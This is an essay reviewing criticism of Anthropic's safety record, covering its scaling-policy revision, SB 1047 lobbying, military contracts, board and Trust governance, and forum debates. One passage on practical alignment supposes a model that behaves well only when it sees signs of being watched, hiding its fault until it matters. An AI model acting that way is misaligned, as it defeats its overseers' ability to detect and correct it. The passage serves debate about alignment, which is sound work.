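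Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund point out that the commitment always had an escape clause. The original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second allowed it whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even so, many people had read the commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

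Anthropic (2026) said that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It kept all its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that being honest was better than leaving promises in place that the company wouldn't keep.

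The revision still fits Ellen's description well. Anthropic kept the protections that were easier to maintain and turned some of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The practical effect became clear in November 2026, when, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Under the February policy, reaching that threshold commits the company to pursue goals on a safety roadmap that it describes as non-binding.

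Weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei saying that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks is a lot to lose in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, although the company's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

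The delay is evidence against the idea that Anthropic will never hold back. But it doesn't address Ellen's complaint about voluntary policies, since Anthropic decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to start again.

### California's SB 1047

Ellen's clearest example of lobbying is Anthropic's work on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. It would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's 2023 pitch.

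In July 2024 Anthropic said it could not support the bill as written. It objected to the state suing companies before any harm had occurred, and to a new agency that would set standards in a field without established best practices. It preferred to make companies liable after a catastrophe. Ellen thinks this is backwards, because safety rules are meant to prevent accidents.

Arnold wrote in a document for Anthropic's employees at the time that he found it hard not to be cynical about the company's position. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew how to write a good safety plan, so the law shouldn't dictate one. It also wanted a company's liability to depend on how good its plan was. Arnold said it had also pushed to remove a whistleblower clause.

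Ellen calls the bill's demands light because it asked only for "reasonable care", but that phrase comes from the amended bill. The version Anthropic opposed required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, a stricter standard, as Anthropic's letter says in a passage Ellen quotes. Legislators softened the wording in August 2024 and dropped the new agency and most of the penalties that could apply before any harm, so Anthropic got much of what it had asked for.

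Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September. Ellen suggests that Anthropic made the veto more likely, citing Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark complained that the company's amendments touched the remit of every committee, which gave each one another chance to kill the bill. The Anthropic employee who distrusted Hao also distrusted Tegmark. But the legislature passed the bill, and Newsom said he objected to it because it covered only the largest models, which was not Anthropic's complaint. There is good evidence that Anthropic weakened SB 1047, but little evidence that it caused the bill to fail.

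In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Ellen gave him credit for this, and later added that Anthropic's staff had also lobbied senators privately. But Ellen also added a reader's point that Amodei wanted state laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency". That limit would have ruled out any law as demanding as SB 1047.

A week after Ellen's post, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that mostly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That was consistent with Ellen's reading. Amodei has since gone further, calling in June 2026 for mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed federal legislation that would add outside auditors and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had resisted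 rules like these, which apply before any harm has happened, in 2024. Its public position has changed a good deal, though the leaked draft bill that Mowshowitz criticised would have overridden much state law.

### Military contracts

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military and intelligence contracts, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic later that month, and Ellen asks whether it would have done so without the deal. Nobody has produced evidence either way, but Amazon had already invested $4 billion before the deal.

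In June 2025 Anthropic launched models for national security customers, and then won a defence contract. Ellen gives the contract's value as $200 million, which was the most the Pentagon could pay under it. Ellen also says that Anthropic went ahead before OpenAI broke its own ban on military uses, but OpenAI had removed that ban from its policy in January 2024, ten months before Anthropic's deal with Palantir.

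Ellen expected Anthropic's leaders to try to keep Claude out of target selection, but warned that they would know little about how agencies used it on classified networks. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 confirmed this. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to a November 2026 *Newsweek* article, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

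Ellen also wrongly claimed in the 2025 post that Anthropic, for fear of losing business, never raised the danger of AI-driven authoritarianism in the United States. Anthropic later asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

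Anthropic went to court. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

Few companies would pick that fight for show, and it is the best evidence against Ellen's claim that Anthropic's leaders give way whenever principle costs money. But Ellen opposes building any system used to kill people, and Anthropic's two conditions still allowed software that helps officers choose targets, provided that a person approves each strike.

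### Cheap risks and costly ones

Ellen's last charge is that Anthropic campaigns on risks it can put off or fix cheaply, and plays down harms that would be expensive to address. The cheap fixes include letting Claude end abusive chats, to protect the welfare of AI models, and adding filters to block advice on making biological weapons. The more expensive problems include pollution from data centres and the income that writers and artists lose to AI. Ellen is "not super confident" about this motive but thinks it roughly fits the company's advocacy.

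Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whom Ellen quotes in the post, has made a similar criticism. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, Khlaaf said that since its first safety policy, Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from the chatbots people use now. She read the policy's February 2026 revision as a sign that the company was "open for business".

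Biological weapons are a poor example of a speculative risk, at least by now, though Anthropic may well have picked a danger that was convenient to talk about. The company wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low. A long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results.

The charge fits copyright better. Ellen noted that Anthropic's lawyers had warned that damages for pirated books could bankrupt it, and that Amodei was not offering to compensate creative workers. Four days after the post appeared, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered the copying of those books but did not compensate writers for work they had lost to AI.

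## How readers responded and the case they made for Anthropic

Ellen's September 2025 post was fairly popular, with a karma score (the net score from users' votes) of 131 on LessWrong and 79 on the EA Forum at last count. Almost all the argument took place on LessWrong. The EA Forum version drew four comments, two of them Ellen's replies and one an automatic summary. The February 2024 post scored lower on the EA Forum, at 42, but drew 29 comments there.

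Readers could upvote the 2025 post without agreeing with its conclusion. Jaan Tallinn, for example, said he had upvoted it in the same comment where he corrected it and defended his investment.

LessWrong's moderators at first kept the post off the front page, which they reserve for writing that is timeless and not "inside baseball", meaning of interest mainly to insiders. The moderator who made the decision had strongly upvoted the post but wasn't sure it met the second criterion. Ellen asked for another look, and a second moderator leaned toward including it. The first then moved the post to the front page, reasoning that Dario Amodei is more of a public figure than a member of the forum.

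One commenter objected to the word "accelerationists" in the title, associating it with people who want AI as fast as possible, or who want society to collapse so that they can build a utopia. Few people at Anthropic want either, the commenter pointed out, and adding "moderate" didn't help, because a "moderate communist" could be a Chinese party leader or a democratic socialist in New York. Ellen kept the title but added a sentence to the introduction saying that the researchers had acted "in effect" as moderate accelerationists, which makes clear that the criticism is of their actions rather than their intentions.

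### An employee's reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee since 2021, distrusted Karen Hao and Max Tegmark as sources. He thought many of the post's factual claims were wrong but didn't list them, saying he lacked the time and energy for a detailed response. Unlike Ellen, he thought that Anthropic had published important safety research and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He said he knew a lot that wasn't public, and that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he had agreed with the post.

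Ellen invited him to point out specific errors. Without them, readers have only his word. His four years inside the company give his view some weight, but an employee who came to agree with Ellen would probably have left, so those still there to reply mostly disagree with Ellen.

Hatfield-Dodds had written down what would make him resign, some of it before he joined. He would leave if he decided Anthropic was bad for the world overall, or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity. He would also leave if the company abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, seriously or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, or misled the public about that policy. He had promised himself not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay. This is a sensible precaution against the kind of bias Ellen describes, though Hatfield-Dodds still decides for himself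 whether Anthropic has met his conditions for resigning.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, which tested the lines Hatfield-Dodds had drawn. A reader asked why this didn't count as a violation. Hatfield-Dodds answered that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions", and that he thought the new version was better for safety, given how little governments and several competitors had done. He said real violations would include knowingly misleading content in a risk report, or retaliation against someone who reported a breach.

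Another reader replied that most people had understood the policy to mean "we won't do this", not "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". On that reading, Anthropic had misled the public by not correcting the confusion. Holden Karnofsky, writing as an Anthropic employee in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, granted that it had been easy to think the policy was binding. Hatfield-Dodds is right that updating a policy differs from violating it, but the distinction doesn't protect the public much, because a company can avoid a violation by rewriting its policy first.

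Raymond Arnold commented on Anthropic's supposed promise not to push the frontier, and one reader who kept checking for replies found the lack of them "somewhat worrying". The lack of replies fits Ellen's account better than the votes do, though forum comments go unanswered for many reasons.

### The board and the Trust

Ellen ended the 2025 post by saying nobody could trust Anthropic's board to enforce its safety policies. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a similar worry with Hatfield-Dodds, who had named abolishing the Trust as a reason to resign. Greenblatt thought the Trust wasn't providing any meaningful oversight and that Anthropic's leaders had strong control over who joined the board.

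Hatfield-Dodds replied that nobody could take away the Trust's right to appoint most of the board without either the Trust's approval or extremely difficult amendments. Anthropic also consulted the trustees on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. He saw the Trust as a backstop against shareholders gradually pulling the company away from its mission, rather than as a day-to-day manager.

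Greenblatt accepted that the Trust had formal control but doubted it had much in practice. It had been slow to use its right to appoint directors. Neither the trustees nor the directors had outside expertise in AI safety, and none of the trustees did the job full time. Greenblatt also pointed to a *Time* article, published after OpenAI's board crisis, in which Anthropic's general counsel reassured investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. He thought such reassurance weakened the Trust, because an institution's power depends partly on what people think it can do.

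Hatfield-Dodds called the article materially wrong. He had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and the committees that appoint them, and found these discussions very frustrating because almost nobody seemed to know how such bodies work. Greenblatt answered that the Trust is supposed to do far more than a normal board, so behaving like one would be nowhere near enough at a company building AGI. A former management consultant who had prepared papers for boards told Greenblatt that empty seats mean little, but agreed with his larger point.

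Greenblatt also listed steps that would reassure him. The Trust could employ a safety researcher who had no Anthropic equity and whom the company couldn't fire. At least one trustee could work full time, and Amodei could tell staff that he wouldn't fight the board if it tried to remove him.

Ellen also replied to Hatfield-Dodds that he was glad to learn the trustees received regular reports, but doubted that the board would fire Dario Amodei after a clear lapse on safety. At the time, the board had five members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, an investor, and two technology executives. OpenAI's board had at least included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

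A year later the board was larger, but the Trust's appointees did not hold a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three, because one of its appointees resigned in May and nobody had replaced him by early October. The three remaining appointees couldn't outvote the other three directors, who included Amodei, because he breaks ties as chief executive. He loses that casting vote when he has a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six wouldn't remove him either. The three appointees made their careers at Netflix, in corporate finance and at the drug company Novartis, so the board still lacked the expertise Greenblatt had asked for.

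The trustees also changed. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Stubbs alongside Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Neil Buddy Shah. Of the three trustees with links to effective altruism in 2025, only Shah remained. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

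Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and says they hold no equity. Holding no equity deals with one conflict of interest, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has another.

The public offering then gave the founders more control. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

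This arrangement reduces the danger Hatfield-Dodds worried about, since outside shareholders can't outvote the founders. But it adds to Ellen's worry, because the people a safety-minded board might need to overrule now hold most of the votes. The evidence since 2025 supports Greenblatt on practical control.

### Should careful people take the jobs?

The main argument for working at Anthropic is about the difference individual employees make, and it doesn't depend on the company's board. One commenter on the 2024 post argued that when someone who worries about AI turns down a job at a leading company, the company hires somebody else, who is probably a little less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing goes on anyway. The commenter also thought that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a company where some staff keep arguing persuasively that AI could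 kill everyone will take that danger more seriously.

The commenter extended this to capabilities research. Engineers who build the models may see developments that a company keeps from its safety staff, and managers may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is to worry. Jacob Coxon, the training researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, is a fair example. Hatfield-Dodds has also criticised people who recommend safety roles but not capabilities roles without weighing everything up.

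Under the 2025 post, the reader who had defended early scaling argued that if people who care about the risk refuse to work on capabilities, AI slows down only slightly, and the main effect is that those who remain care less about the risk. The reader agreed that Anthropic's leaders had brought powerful AI significantly closer, but thought one more employee would barely affect the timing and could do much more about the risk. A second reader compared Ellen's own figure of over $600 billion a year invested in AI with the less than $0.2 billion spent on safety, and argued that doubling the safety effort would be far easier than noticeably reducing the rest of the investment. Even so, this reader wasn't fully convinced that Anthropic was good for the world, and wondered why companies that claimed to care about the risk were racing each other instead of making a deal.

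Ellen replied by asking what difference concern about AI risk had made at OpenAI, where Amodei's circle had made a point of expressing it while scaling GPT. The reader answered that it is indirectly useful to have companies at the front that take the risk seriously.

Ellen's broader answer, which he had already given to 80,000 Hours, is that collective refusal sends a public signal. He admitted to Tallinn that if the community had turned against Anthropic at the start, it would have alienated the founders and lost its influence over the company and any money from it. Ellen also wanted insiders to help people sue by revealing harms that already existed, such as the use of copyrighted books as training data. If insiders waited for an immediate danger before blowing the whistle, he thought, the companies would by then be too powerful to restrain.

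The replacement argument is stronger today than it was in 2021. An engineer who turns Anthropic down now changes very little, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can easily find another. In 2021 Anthropic was a small start-up that recruited partly on its reputation for safety, and a refusal by the whole community might have slowed it down. Ellen's criticism is mostly about that earlier period, while his critics are mostly thinking of people looking for jobs today.

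The argument also depends on careful employees changing the company more than it changes them. If beliefs inside an organisation converge, the newcomers' beliefs will shift too, which is what Ellen worries will happen to people who work long hours among well-paid colleagues.

The reader who defended early scaling also wanted a truce between people who favour practical work at the companies and people who favour theoretical work outside them, since the reader thought the two groups would rarely convince each other. The reader supported funding theoretical approaches that looked doomed, in case they weren't, and asked critics to show AI companies the same restraint instead of treating every mistake as proof of corruption. This is a principled reason for going easy on Anthropic, unrelated to money or friendship, but from outside it would look much like deference.

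### Can practical safety work succeed?

Ellen and this reader eventually agreed on what divided them. The reader thought that people who want to slow the companies down had in common a strong pessimism about the kind of practical alignment work that leading companies can do. Ellen accepted this as "our crux" and added that people with very different outlooks share the pessimism. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, a critic of large language models who is more concerned with the harm they do now.

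The reader admitted that nobody can guarantee a safe AGI, but said that nobody can guarantee that a language model will learn grammar either, and models learn it very reliably. The reader also argued that an AGI that accepts correction and doesn't kill people is a coherent goal, which current models already understand. Ellen agreed that companies can train a language model to follow corrections, but he thinks it is impossible to build something into a fully autonomous AI that would keep it on target as it keeps learning and maintaining itself, with an acceptably low risk of human extinction over hundreds of years.

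Neither argument settles the question. A model's bad grammar shows up in ordinary use and training corrects it, but a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched might not show its fault until it matters. However, Ellen asks for assurance over centuries that people don't have for other dangerous technologies, and failing to prove safety doesn't prove that safety is impossible.

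A third person in the exchange took a position between them, agreeing that successful alignment work will most likely come from people close to the most advanced models but doubting that it would be enough without better theory. This commenter also thought Anthropic looked "suspiciously business-success-seeking" and poorly prepared to resist financial pressure.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, and its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. This was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. So practical methods haven't failed in the way Ellen predicts, but they also haven't yet been tested on a model capable of the worst harm. Anthropic delayed its next big training run in November, partly to improve alignment, so it presumably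 wasn't satisfied with its methods.

Anthropic's business plan is a problem for defenders who count on a gradual take-off, as the reader who wanted a truce did. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company will lose to rivals if it can't do this. If the plan works, progress is likely to become more sudden.

### Ellen's reputation and Samin's post

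Some readers had already formed opinions of Ellen before the 2025 post. In an earlier discussion that touched on funding for AI Safety Camp, one LessWrong commenter wrote that he kept making "incomprehensible arguments that don't make any sense" about why AGI can't be controlled, and that he reacted badly when people explained the problems. Another said he seemed to have "gone off the deep end". Ellen asked whether this was a quick impression, a complaint about particular conversations or a basic disagreement, and objected to people publicly judging him before discussing the substance. The first commenter said that many people had already given Ellen feedback.

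Readers had good reason to ask for specifics and to lose patience after long arguments. Most of the 2025 post doesn't depend on the impossibility argument. For example, whether Anthropic weakened SB 1047 has nothing to do with whether anyone can control AGI. But Ellen's reputation makes it harder to tell why people dismiss him, since someone who ignores the post may be deferring to Anthropic or may have stopped reading Ellen.

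That makes the response to another critic, Mikhail Samin, useful. His "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", published on 29 November 2025, argued that the company's leaders had broken or quietly walked back safety commitments, misled people and lobbied against strong regulation. Much of it overlapped with Ellen's post, but it concentrated on whether Anthropic keeps its word.

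Samin's post met some of the same resistance. One critic wanted fewer claims with better evidence for each, and thought the post mostly created "a miasma of distrust" between Anthropic and LessWrong. Another commenter replied that the post's best quality was that it stuck closely to the facts, and objected that the discussion had drifted into psychoanalysing the people involved. On the EA Forum, a reader called the post very thorough and largely agreed with it. Samin doesn't have Ellen's reputation but drew a similar mix of agreement and irritation, so that reputation probably doesn't explain all of the resistance to Ellen's post.

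Samin's reputation improved after Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was unimpressed by people who claimed to have predicted the change in private, but thought Samin's public post gave him very good standing to say "I told you so". Ellen had publicly warned about the policy nearly three months before Samin's post.
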